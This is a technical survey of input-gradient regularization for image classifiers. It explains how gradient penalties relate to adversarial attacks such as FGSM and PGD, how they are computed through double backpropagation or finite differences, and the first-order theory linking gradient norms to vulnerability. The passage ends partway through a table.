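# Input-gradient regularization for adversarial robustness and interpretability

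## Input gradients as explanations and as guides for attacks

Input-gradient regularization is a way of training a classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, so that small changes to the input have little effect on the output. It adds a penalty to the training objective that grows with the size of the input gradient, the derivative of the model's loss or output with respect to each input value, such as a pixel's brightness. The method dates from the early 1990s, when it was meant to improve accuracy on new data. Later researchers used it to make classifiers harder to fool and their decisions easier to explain. Both aims involve the input gradient, because many attacks use it to choose how to change an input and many explanations display it.

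### One vector with two uses

A differentiable classifier is a function with adjustable parameters θ that takes an input x, here a list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each class. Training adjusts θ to make a loss L small on labelled examples. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single image is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. Ordinary training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to θ. The input gradient is the gradient of the same loss with respect to x, with θ held fixed, so it has one entry per pixel.

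In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so the input x holds 784 numbers between 0 (no ink) and 1 (full ink). The model has one weight per pixel and computes a score s = w·x + b, which a logistic function turns into the probability p that the image shows, say, a 7.

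The derivative of the score with respect to the pixels is w. If a pixel's weight is 2, raising its value by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, and changing a pixel with weight 0 has no effect. Drawing the absolute values of the weights as an image therefore shows which pixels matter, and this image is called a saliency map. An attacker uses the derivative of the loss, which for an image of a 7 is −(1 − p)·w, the same vector reversed and rescaled. To raise the loss, the attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight and raises every pixel with a negative one. If no pixel may move by more than ε, this lowers the score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

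That sum can be large even when every term is small. Suppose the weights average 0.05 in absolute value and ε is 0.25. The score then falls by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8, which is enough to take the probability of a 7 from 99% to below 1%. In the actual experiment, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues also printed the pattern of pluses and minuses used in the attack, and remarked that a person would not readily see its connection to 3s and 7s. The pattern was therefore a poor explanation when viewed as a picture, even though the attack that used it was nearly perfect.

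In a deep network the gradient is different for every image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, therefore used the best linear approximation to the network near a given image, whose weights are the derivative of the class score at that image. Their saliency map shows the absolute value of each weight (for colour images, the largest across the colour channels) and takes one backward pass to compute. They interpret it as a map of the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. Four years earlier Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, had proposed the gradient of the class probability as an "explanation vector". The sign of each entry shows whether increasing that feature raises or lowers the probability, and its size shows how strongly.

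These papers take gradients of different quantities, and outside the logistic example the choice matters. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks towards zero as the model's probability for the correct class approaches 1, even if the class score is still highly sensitive to the pixels. A small gradient of the loss may therefore mean that the model is insensitive to the pixels, or only that it is very confident.

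### Adversarial examples, budgets and attacks

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible change to a test image could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily. The altered images also tended to fool other networks, including ones with a different number of layers or different training data. This property, called transferability, lets an attacker prepare examples on one model and use them against another. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates adversarial examples with two pictures of a panda that look identical to the human eye, though a network classifies only the first correctly.

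*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) formally defines an adversarial example. Given an image x that the model classifies correctly, an image z is adversarial if the model assigns it to a different class, its pixel values are valid, and its distance from x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. How much change ε allows depends on the norm used to measure distance. Under the max norm (ℓ∞), the distance is the largest change to any single pixel. Under the Euclidean norm (ℓ2), it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.25 gives a distance of 0.25 in the max norm and 7 in the Euclidean norm.

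The attack on the 3s and 7s was an instance of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for models of any kind:

z = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attack changes every pixel by exactly ε, increasing it where the gradient is positive and decreasing it where the gradient is negative. For logistic regression, no other change within the max-norm limit increases the loss more. Deep networks are not linear, so for them the single step only approximates the worst-case change. Even so, at ε = 0.25 a stronger MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

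Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one large step with many small ones. The attacker starts at x or at a random point within the budget. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient, moves each pixel a little in the direction of its sign, and pulls back any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

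Croce and Hein later showed that PGD can still fail, and attributed this to its fixed step size and its usual objective, the cross-entropy. One published defence produced such extreme scores that almost every entry of the loss gradient rounded to zero, which left PGD with no useful direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant didn't change the model's decisions, but it made the estimate of the model's robustness much more accurate. This problem is called gradient masking, where a model looks robust because its gradients don't lead the attack to nearby adversarial inputs.

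Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, one using the cross-entropy and the other an objective that doesn't change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, also uses gradients. Unlike white-box attacks, which have full access to the model, the fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that only queries the model's outputs, so misleading gradients don't affect it. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses AutoAttack, citing its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and diversity of attacks.

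Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a given attack alters them within a given perturbation budget. A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, and a result from FGSM alone is weak evidence of robustness.

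Researchers usually judge other defences against adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues formulate it as two nested searches. The inner search finds the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and the outer search adjusts θ to minimise that worst-case loss. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and updates the model on the results. "PGD-3" means three gradient steps per perturbation, and each step requires another pass through the network. Adversarial training also usually lowers clean accuracy. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The normally trained network had 90.9% clean accuracy and 4.8% robust accuracy under PGD, while the adversarially trained network had 80.5% and 54.3%.

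### From generalization to robustness and explanation

The gradient penalty predates all of these attacks. Drucker and Le Cun (1991) proposed it in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* to help networks read characters they had not seen in training, not to defend against an adversary, and they extended the work in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992). They reasoned that a small change to an input pattern ought not to change the output, and that training could enforce this with an extra term built from the network's derivatives. The method is called double backpropagation because training differentiates a quantity that is already a derivative. Drucker and Le Cun reported significant improvements on several architectures and test sets, especially with architectures that had already performed very well.

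*Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori, 2017) reports that other researchers rediscovered the idea several times, most often as a defence against attacks. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) describes an early case. In 2014, Gu and Rigazio proposed penalizing the full Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. They judged that this required too much computation, so they penalized each layer's derivatives separately. This constrains a network more tightly than the original proposal, and later researchers found that it hurt accuracy on clean data and did little for robustness.

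Two papers from Harvard combined the penalty with the use of gradients as explanations. The first, *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), addressed models that predict well for bad reasons. Its example was a model of risk in pneumonia patients that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. Asthmatic patients in the data had done well because hospitals gave them better care, so a hospital that used the model to assign care would have put them in danger. An explanation can expose such a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task. To correct the shortcut as well, Ross and colleagues had annotators mark the inputs that should be irrelevant and penalized the input gradient only there, which this report calls a masked penalty. If the mask covers every input, the penalty applies to the whole gradient,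 as in Drucker and Le Cun's work.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) then studied the unmasked penalty, which uses no annotation, in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (published at AAAI in 2018). Earlier authors had mentioned double backpropagation as a possible defence, but Ross and Doshi-Velez knew of no analysis of how well it worked. Ross's master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), put both projects into one framework, in which the unmasked penalty is a special case where the trainer asks only that explanations be simple.

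### The joint hypothesis

Raw input gradients of image classifiers look noisy when drawn as saliency maps, so researchers developed techniques that average them over many nearby images or along a path from a blank image. The averaged maps look cleaner, but they may hide what the model is sensitive to. Attackers use the raw gradients, and if these are large in the background of a photograph, the model is sensitive to the background. Ross and Doshi-Velez suggested that the noise might be a symptom of a fault in the model, in which case it would be better to fix the model than to smooth the map.

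They hypothesized that training a model to have smooth input gradients with fewer extreme values would make it both more interpretable and more resistant to adversarial examples. At the end of the paper, they conjectured more broadly that progress towards either property, by whatever method, would probably be progress towards both. Goodfellow and colleagues' work had already hinted at this, as adversarial training left a network with visibly more localized and interpretable weights. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) now treat it as established that adversarially trained networks have sparser and more readable saliency maps. They find this surprising because nothing in adversarial training explicitly requires such maps.

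Calling a model "more robust and more interpretable" combines three claims that need separate evidence. One is that the model resists small attacks, which is tested by measuring robust accuracy under strong and varied attacks, with the norm and budget stated. Small gradients on the test images are not enough, because they only show how the loss changes very close to each image, and a very confident model can have small loss gradients without being robust.

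Another claim is that the gradients look sensible to people. Researchers call gradients perceptually aligned if they resemble recognizable features of the object, and plausible if they highlight the evidence a person would point to. Researchers can test this claim with human ratings or comparisons with hand-drawn outlines, neither of which involves an attack. A map can meet one visual criterion but lack another quality that users care about. On CIFAR-10, for example, Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training concentrated the saliency maps on fewer pixels but also made them somewhat less stable relative to changes in the model's output.

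The hardest claim to establish is fidelity, meaning that the gradients show what the model relies on. The gradient gives the exact effect of an infinitesimal change, but reliance also concerns what would happen if a piece of evidence were absent. For example, a network might recognize 7s by a grey square in the corner of the image and be almost certain of its answer. The probability has then nearly levelled off, so its derivative is close to zero everywhere, including in the square, yet erasing the square could reverse the prediction. Ross and colleagues acknowledged that gradients can be uninformatively small far from the decision boundary. A penalty on the gradient inside the square might therefore remove the square from the gradient map while the network still relies on it. Testing for this requires removing or altering the evidence and observing the output.

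Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this with shortcuts they planted in the training images. Training methods that constrain the explanation raised its agreement with the object's outline by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points on test images where the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Neither improvement reliably came with higher fidelity.

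## How the penalties are written and computed

An unmasked penalty is an extra term in the training objective, equal to λ times some measure of the input gradient's size, averaged over the training images. Versions differ in what they differentiate (the loss, the log-probabilities or the class scores) and in the norm they apply to the gradient. Masked penalties use similar formulas, restricted to the marked pixels.

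### Four penalties and what they leave free

In their main experiments, Ross and Doshi-Velez minimized

L + λ‖∇ₓL‖₂²

where the second term is λ times the sum of the squared entries of the loss gradient. Drucker and Le Cun's original version had the same form with a quadratic loss in place of the cross-entropy.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, used the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of the entries without squaring them:

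0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

Here ε is the attacker's budget under the max norm, which is 4/255 in the experiments. The network receives pixel values divided by a standard deviation σ of 0.225, so dividing ε by σ puts the budget in the same units as the network's input. The second term is a weight of 1.2 times the most an attacker could raise the loss if the loss were exactly linear around the image.

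The choice of norm matters when a gradient is spread across many pixels. A gradient with a single nonzero entry of 1 and a gradient with a hundred entries of 0.1 have the same ℓ2 norm, but their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 10. An attacker who may change every pixel by ε can therefore raise the loss ten times as much with the second, to first order. Finlay and Oberman (2019) accordingly paired the ℓ1 penalty with max-norm attacks and the ℓ2 penalty with Euclidean ones in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*.

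Both penalties act on the loss gradient, so higher confidence alone can reduce them. Suppose there are only two classes. Let p be the probability of the correct class, and let g be the input gradient of the difference between the two class scores. The loss gradient is then −(1 − p)g. At p = 0.99, its magnitude is a hundredth of g's, so the penalty can be small even when g is large.

Ross and Doshi-Velez also tried a penalty that ignores the label. They replaced the true label with equal weight on all K classes, which gives

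λ‖∇ₓC‖₂², with C = −(1/K)(log p₁ + … + log p_K)

C is the sum of the log-probabilities multiplied by −1/K. This penalty is called "certainty sensitivity" because it measures how quickly the prediction moves towards or away from complete uncertainty. With two classes, ∇ₓC equals (p − ½)g. At p = 0.99 it is almost half of g, so high confidence no longer makes the penalty small when g is large. At p = ½ it is zero however large g is, so the penalty does not constrain the model exactly on the boundary between the classes.

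In their comparison, the loss-gradient penalty gave slightly better accuracy under FGSM, though it was sometimes more sensitive to the value of λ. The certainty penalty sometimes destabilized training. They also tried replacing the label with two other targets: probabilities from a separately trained network, which worked about as well as the true labels, and the model's own probabilities, which seemed to have no effect.

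The broadest penalty covers the full Jacobian, which has one row of derivatives for each class. Its usual measure is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of all the squared entries:

L + λ‖J‖²_F, with ‖J‖²_F = ‖∇ₓs₁‖₂² + … + ‖∇ₓs_K‖₂²

where s₁ to s_K are the class scores, also called logits. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization*, used such a term as one part of a defence. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) contrasts it with a penalty on the correct class's row alone. The single-row version leaves the other scores free to respond sharply to the pixels, although an attacker can succeed just as well by raising a wrong class's score as by lowering the right one.

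A network can't reduce a penalty on the scores' Jacobian just by becoming more confident, because p doesn't appear in it. But the penalty also restrains harmless changes. If changing a pixel adds the same amount to every score, the probabilities stay the same, yet that pixel still adds to the penalty. Penalizing the Jacobian of the probabilities would avoid this, but the network could then reduce the penalty by becoming more confident. Varga and colleagues compared the two penalties on 2,000 MNIST training images and found that the one on the scores worked somewhat better.

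Researchers have also penalized other measures of the Jacobian's size. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) uses the two-to-infinity norm, which is the Euclidean length of the Jacobian's longest row. That row belongs to the class score that a Euclidean perturbation can change most. The paper reports better generalization and robustness for a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which are datasets of small photographs with 100 and 200 classes.

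### One step of double backpropagation

Gradient descent needs the derivative of the whole objective with respect to the parameters, so the penalty requires differentiating ∇ₓL with respect to them. A model with one weight, w, illustrates every step. Its prediction is wx, its loss is L = (wx − y)²/2 and its penalty is λ(dL/dx)². Suppose w = 2, x = 1 and y = 1.

1. The forward pass gives a prediction of 2, an error wx − y of 1 and a loss of 0.5.
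2. The first backward pass gives two derivatives. With respect to the weight, the loss has derivative (wx − y)x = 1, as in ordinary training. With respect to the input, it has derivative (wx − y)w = 2, so the penalty is 4λ.
3. The second backward pass differentiates the penalty with respect to w. The expression (wx − y)w contains w twice. Through the error it changes at the rate xw = 2, and through the multiplier it changes at the rate wx − y = 1, which makes 3 in all. The derivative of a square is twice the quantity times its rate of change, so the penalty contributes λ × 2 × 2 × 3 = 12λ.
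4. The update subtracts the step size times 1 + 12λ.

With λ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, the total gradient is 2.2 and w moves from 2 to 1.78. Without the penalty it would move to 1.9. The input gradient falls from 2 to 1.39 with the penalty and to 1.71 without it.

If training continues on this one example, w approaches 1 in both cases. The error and the loss gradient are then zero, although the prediction still rises by 1 for every unit of x. With a penalty on the prediction's own slope, λw², w would instead settle at 1/(1 + 2λ), about 0.83, which leaves a small error but makes the function flatter. When no setting of the weights fits every example, the loss-gradient penalty changes the final weights too.

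*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) describes the same procedure for deep networks. The forward pass and the first backward pass together form a network of twice the original depth, whose output is the penalty. Training then runs ordinary backpropagation through this longer network, first through the layers of the first backward pass and then through those of the forward pass. These two parts correspond to the two routes by which w affected the input gradient in the example.

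Training never builds the full table of second derivatives, which would have nearly four trillion entries for a 224 by 224 colour image and a network with 25 million parameters. It needs only the table's product with one vector, the input gradient. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) explains how software computes this product. The software records the operations of the first backward pass, reduces the result to a single number and differentiates that number. This takes a few lines of code in PyTorch. The paper's own penalty acts on activations inside the network instead of pixels. Because it concerns only one known direction, a single forward calculation can supply the derivative along that direction, which removes one of the backward passes.

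Etmann counted the operations in a training step, where one operation applies a layer's weights in either direction. A 50-layer network needs 99 operations for an ordinary step and 199 with a penalty on the loss gradient, since the first backward pass serves both the loss and the penalty. A penalty on the gradient of a different quantity, such as one class's probability, needs a separate backward pass, which brings the total to 248. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that the loss-gradient penalty slightly more than doubled their time per batch, which agrees with Etmann's count.

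The exact Jacobian penalty takes much more computation, because each class requires its own passes. With 50 layers and ten classes, the penalty alone takes 1,540 operations. Etmann's improved algorithm for networks with piecewise linear activations reduces this to 1,099, but the number of operations still grows with the number of classes.

*Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* avoids this growth by estimating the norm from random directions. Each training step draws a random unit vector v in output space and computes the input gradient of v·s, where s is the vector of class scores. The squared length of this gradient, multiplied by the number of classes, equals ‖J‖²_F on average. An individual estimate can be far off, but training averages over thousands of them. In the paper's MNIST experiments, using one random direction, three directions or the exact calculation made a negligible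 difference to accuracy and to the final size of the Jacobian. Varga and colleagues also found no loss of accuracy from using a random projection.

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) also describes an estimate that uses a random direction in input space. It multiplies the Jacobian by that direction in a forward calculation and measures the length of the result. Because the random vector has the same shape as an image, the trainer can choose which changes to the image to penalize, for example by excluding those that only scale the whole image up or down.

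### Replacing the second derivative with a difference

Finlay and Oberman avoided double backpropagation altogether. The length of a gradient is the rate at which the loss rises in its steepest direction, and two evaluations of the loss a short distance apart can estimate that rate. The method first computes the input gradient in the ordinary way and divides it by its length to get a direction d. It then moves the image a small distance h along d, and uses

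‖∇ₓL(x)‖₂² ≈ ((L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h)²

The program then treats d as a constant, so the formula contains only ordinary losses and a normal backward pass gives its derivative with respect to the parameters. When h is very small, holding d fixed adds no error of its own, because a small change in a vector affects its length only through the component along the vector.

In the one-weight example, d is 1. With h = 0.01, the two losses are 0.5202 and 0.5, so the estimated slope is 2.02 instead of 2. The penalty's contribution to the weight gradient is about 12.2λ instead of 12λ.

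The error of 0.02 comes from the curvature of the loss. Finlay and Oberman bound the error in the estimated slope by ω(h)/h, where ω(h) is the largest error that a linear approximation of the loss can make within distance h. They divide the gradient by its length so that the step size doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. Otherwise, a large gradient would put the second evaluation too far away for the approximation to hold.

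They regard the remaining error as partly useful. A small gradient protects an image only if the loss is nearly linear around it, and the finite difference includes some of the curvature at scale h. Minimizing the finite difference therefore also discourages curvature, which an exact gradient norm does not measure. However, the effect covers only a very short distance. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, a Euclidean step of 0.01 changes a typical value by about a twentieth of one brightness level, while attackers may change every value by several levels.

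For the ℓ1 penalty, the method replaces d with the vector of the gradient's signs, divided by √N, where N is the number of input values. The result estimates the squared ℓ1 norm divided by N, and λ can absorb the factor of 1/N.

The finite-difference method was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for MNIST and about 50% faster on those sized for CIFAR-10. Finlay and Oberman judged that double backpropagation could not scale to large networks, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later used it to train a vision transformer on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

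### Why ReLU networks are awkward

Many image classifiers use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. A network of ReLUs divides the space of images into regions. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the pixels, so its slope is constant. The slope jumps at the border between two regions.

A single unit with score s = max(0, 2x + b), bias b = −1 and input x = 0.6 is active and has a slope of 2. Lowering b below −1.2 would switch the unit off and reduce the slope to 0. But a tiny change in b leaves the slope at 2, so the derivative of the penalty with respect to b is zero. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the slope only by shrinking the weight.

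The same happens in deep networks. The slope of a score is a product of weights and on-off switches, one for each unit, and the biases affect only the switches. Etmann proves that a penalty on the gradient of a score has zero gradient with respect to every bias in a ReLU network, and Fel and colleagues derive the same result for their penalty on internal activations. This reduces the computation, because one of the passes would carry only zeros and the program can skip it. The 50-layer network then needs 199 operations instead of 248.

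A penalty on the loss gradient does send a signal to the biases. For the cross-entropy, the loss gradient is a weighted sum of the score gradients:

∇ₓL = (p₁ − y₁)∇ₓs₁ + … + (p_K − y_K)∇ₓs_K

where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The score gradients are constant within a region, but the probabilities are not. They come from the softmax, a smooth function of the scores, and every active bias can alter the scores. Yet this signal tells training only how the model's confidence would change. It still contains nothing about the jumps at the borders, which may be where most of the possible reduction lies.

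Etmann fitted a small ReLU network to a sine curve to test how much the jumps matter. For one training point, the derivatives of the penalty jumped as a weight or bias varied. Averaged over a batch of 256 points, they became almost smooth, because the many jumps were small and close together. Etmann concluded that the jumps are not a serious problem in practice.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for large networks under strong penalties. They point out that a step of gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce the penalty where the gradient itself is not differentiable. Their ReLU network failed to train at a penalty strength where otherwise identical networks with smooth activations trained successfully. Their evidence is more relevant to robust classifiers because Etmann plotted the penalty for a network with one input and did not train a large model against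 it. But ReLU doesn't rule out the method at lower strengths. Finlay and Oberman trained ReLU networks with finite differences, which can provide some of the missing signal because, if a border lies between x and x + hd, the difference between the losses at those two points depends on the border's position.

Smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU bend gradually where ReLU has a corner. Their slope changes with the unit's input, so every bias affects the slope. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) recommends using a smoother activation instead of the penalty. It describes an explicit penalty on the Jacobian as effective but computationally demanding, whereas smoother activations reduce the network's curvature without an extra loss term.

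### Choosing λ and keeping training stable

Values of λ from different papers are not comparable because they multiply different quantities. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* used a λ of 0.01 for its Jacobian penalty on MNIST, Liu and colleagues used 0.5, and Finlay and Oberman used 0.1 and 1. Pixel units also matter. Storing brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides every derivative by 255, so a squared penalty needs a λ about 65,000 times larger to have the same effect.

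Trainers therefore choose λ by experiment. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained models with different values of λ and tested them on validation images that FGSM had altered to fool a different model. They kept the λ that gave the highest accuracy on these images, provided that the model was still at least 97% as accurate on unaltered images. However, the λ that does best against single-step FGSM may not be the one that does best against PGD or AutoAttack.

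Near the best value of the penalty weight λ, small changes trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues raised λ from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowered the weight of the ordinary loss to match, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.9 percentage points and clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. Robust accuracy was highest at 1.4, and a stronger penalty lowered both.

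Training is most delicate at the start, particularly for a network that has already been trained normally. The loss gradients of a normally trained vision transformer had an average ℓ1 norm of about 3,900, compared with 37 for an adversarially trained one of the same design. A penalty strong enough to matter at the end of training is therefore about a hundred times larger at the beginning, and an ordinary step could ruin the network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found it extremely important to begin with a warm-up period at a very low learning rate (0.00001) and to use an adaptive optimizer, which scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Without these precautions, accuracy collapsed even in networks with smooth activations, which they suggest may explain some earlier disappointing results. Ross and Doshi-Velez also used an adaptive optimizer, Adam, with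 a learning rate of 0.0002 for 15,000 batches of 256 images.

A classifier that gives the same answer to every image has an input gradient of zero, so it minimizes all of these penalties. Too large a λ pushes the model toward this constant answer. On photographs of house numbers, Ross and Doshi-Velez saw that stronger penalties made networks slower to reach high clean accuracy, which is normal and may only call for longer training. The over-regularized networks also had the same accuracy on clean and attacked images, and the gradients of all their log-probabilities had become equal. A shrinking gap between clean and robust accuracy is therefore an improvement only if clean accuracy remains high.

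## Theory: what a small input gradient guarantees about attacks

A small input gradient protects an image only if the loss is close to linear within the perturbation budget. In that case, the size of the gradient predicts how much the strongest attack can raise the loss.

### The damage to first order

Let g be the loss gradient ∇ₓL at an image x, and let δ be the attacker's change to the image. If δ is small enough to ignore its square and higher powers, then

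L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d

where d is the number of input values. Under the max norm, each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever happens to the other pixels. The attacker gains most from pixel i by moving it by ε in the direction of gᵢ's sign, which adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. Over all the pixels this comes to ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|), or ε‖g‖₁. So a max-norm attack of size ε raises the loss by about ε times the ℓ1 norm of its gradient, and FGSM is the attack that does so.

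*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) states the general rule. If the ℓp norm of δ can be at most ε, an attacker can raise the loss by about ε‖g‖_q, where ℓq is the dual norm of ℓp, meaning 1/p + 1/q = 1. Suppose a two-pixel image has gradient (3, 4). Under the max norm, the attacker moves both pixels by ε and raises the loss by about 7ε. Under the Euclidean norm, which is its own dual, the best change points along the gradient and raises the loss by about 5ε. If the limit is on the total change across pixels (p = 1), the attacker changes only the second pixel and raises the loss by about 4ε.

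Random noise does much less damage than an attack, because its effects on different pixels mostly cancel. It is also a poor substitute for attacks during training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one MNIST network on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on FGSM examples.

### The penalty as one-step adversarial training

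In their adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues minimized the average of the loss on the original image and the loss on its FGSM version. Substituting the first-order estimate gives

½L(x) + ½L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖₁

which is an ℓ1 gradient penalty with λ = ε/2. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same for other norms, with the dual norm in the penalty. Training only on the attacked images, as Mądry and colleagues did, doubles the weight to ε.

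The equivalence explains how adversarial training avoids double backpropagation. Adversarial training computes the ordinary parameter gradient at x + δ instead of at x. To first order, the difference between those two gradients is the second-derivative term that the penalty would add.

An attacker with a fixed budget corresponds to a penalty on the gradient norm itself, whereas Drucker and Le Cun, and Ross and Doshi-Velez, penalized its square. Finlay and Oberman derive the squared version from an attacker who can move any distance r and maximizes the increase in loss minus r²/(2τ), so a larger τ favours larger moves. If the gradient has dual norm G, this net gain is Gr − r²/(2τ) to first order. It is largest at r = τG, where it equals τG²/2. A squared penalty thus corresponds to an attacker who moves further on images where the loss is steeper. If the loss curves upwards at a rate of at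 most C, the net gain is at most τG²/(2(1 − τC)), provided that τ is less than 1/C.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the equivalence by training small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, one-step attacks and seven-step PGD, each at many strengths. The penalties and the corresponding one-step attacks produced almost identical gradient norms, clean accuracy and vulnerability. Across nearly all the methods, a network's average gradient norm was enough to predict its vulnerability to PGD. The choice between the ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties hardly mattered after rescaling, because the two norms were nearly proportional across networks. However, the attacks used a max-norm budget of only 0.5% of the pixel range. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about six times larger, so curvature can matter more.

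### The effect of image size

The ℓ1 norm adds up contributions from every pixel, so larger images can be more vulnerable. If a single output is connected directly to d pixels, standard initialization draws the weights with variance 1/d, which keeps the typical size of the output the same for any d. A typical weight is then about 1/√d, and the ℓ1 norm is about d × 1/√d = √d. Doubling an image's height and width quadruples d and doubles the damage from an attack with the same ε. Goodfellow and colleagues predicted growth proportional to d because they did not account for the smaller weights in larger models.

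Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √d result for a broad class of deep ReLU networks, both fully connected and convolutional. They make these assumptions:

- Each ReLU blocks half of its inputs, independently of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and no path through the network crosses a layer twice.
- Every weight has mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to its neuron.
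- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights within one neuron are uncorrelated.
- Every pixel has the same pattern of connections to the output, which is nearly true of convolutional networks except at the image's edges.

The growth is the same for every ℓp attack if the budget allows the same typical change per pixel at every image size.

These assumptions describe a network before training. To test whether the result holds after training, the researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which adds no information. The gradient's ℓ1 norm still grew in proportion to √d, an eightfold increase from the smallest images to the largest, while clean accuracy did not depend on size. Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth and eventually stopped it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall. The theorems do not cover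 residual networks, and average pooling makes the gradients smaller than the theorems predict.

A large first-order estimate alone does not prove that an attack succeeds, but *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* proves it for convolutional networks with random weights. With probability at least 95%, a single gradient step changes the predicted class, at a Euclidean distance of order ‖x‖/√d for typical images. The proof shows that the gradient barely changes within that distance. It requires a smooth activation, a fixed number of layers, and widths that do not increase much from layer to layer.

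### A logistic example

A logistic classifier with 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1, shows how accurate the first-order estimate is. The classifier gives a correctly classified image a score of 2, so the score must fall by 2, the margin, before the label flips.

The loss is log(1 + e⁻²) = 0.127. The model gives the correct class a probability of 0.881, so each entry of the loss gradient has size (1 − 0.881) × 0.1 = 0.0119, and the ℓ1 norm is 1.192. For a max-norm attack with ε = 0.1, the first-order estimate of the new loss is 0.127 + 0.1 × 1.192 = 0.246.

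The attack lowers the score by 0.1 × 100 × 0.1 = 1, which leaves a margin of 1 and a loss of log(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.313. FGSM still finds the best attack, but the estimate misses more than a third of the increase in loss because it ignores curvature. As the margin falls from 2 to 1, the probability of the wrong class rises from 0.119 to 0.269, so the loss becomes more than twice as steep. Adding the second-order term, ½ × 0.881 × 0.119 × 1² = 0.052, raises the estimate to 0.299, and higher-order terms account for the rest.

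### Saturation and gradient masking

Multiplying all the weights and any bias by 5 makes every score five times larger and leaves every decision unchanged. The attacker must then lower the score by 10 instead of 2, but each unit of ε lowers it by 50 instead of 10, so the label still flips at ε = 0.2. The loss gradient, however, is about 525 times smaller.

| | Weights of 0.1 | Weights of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
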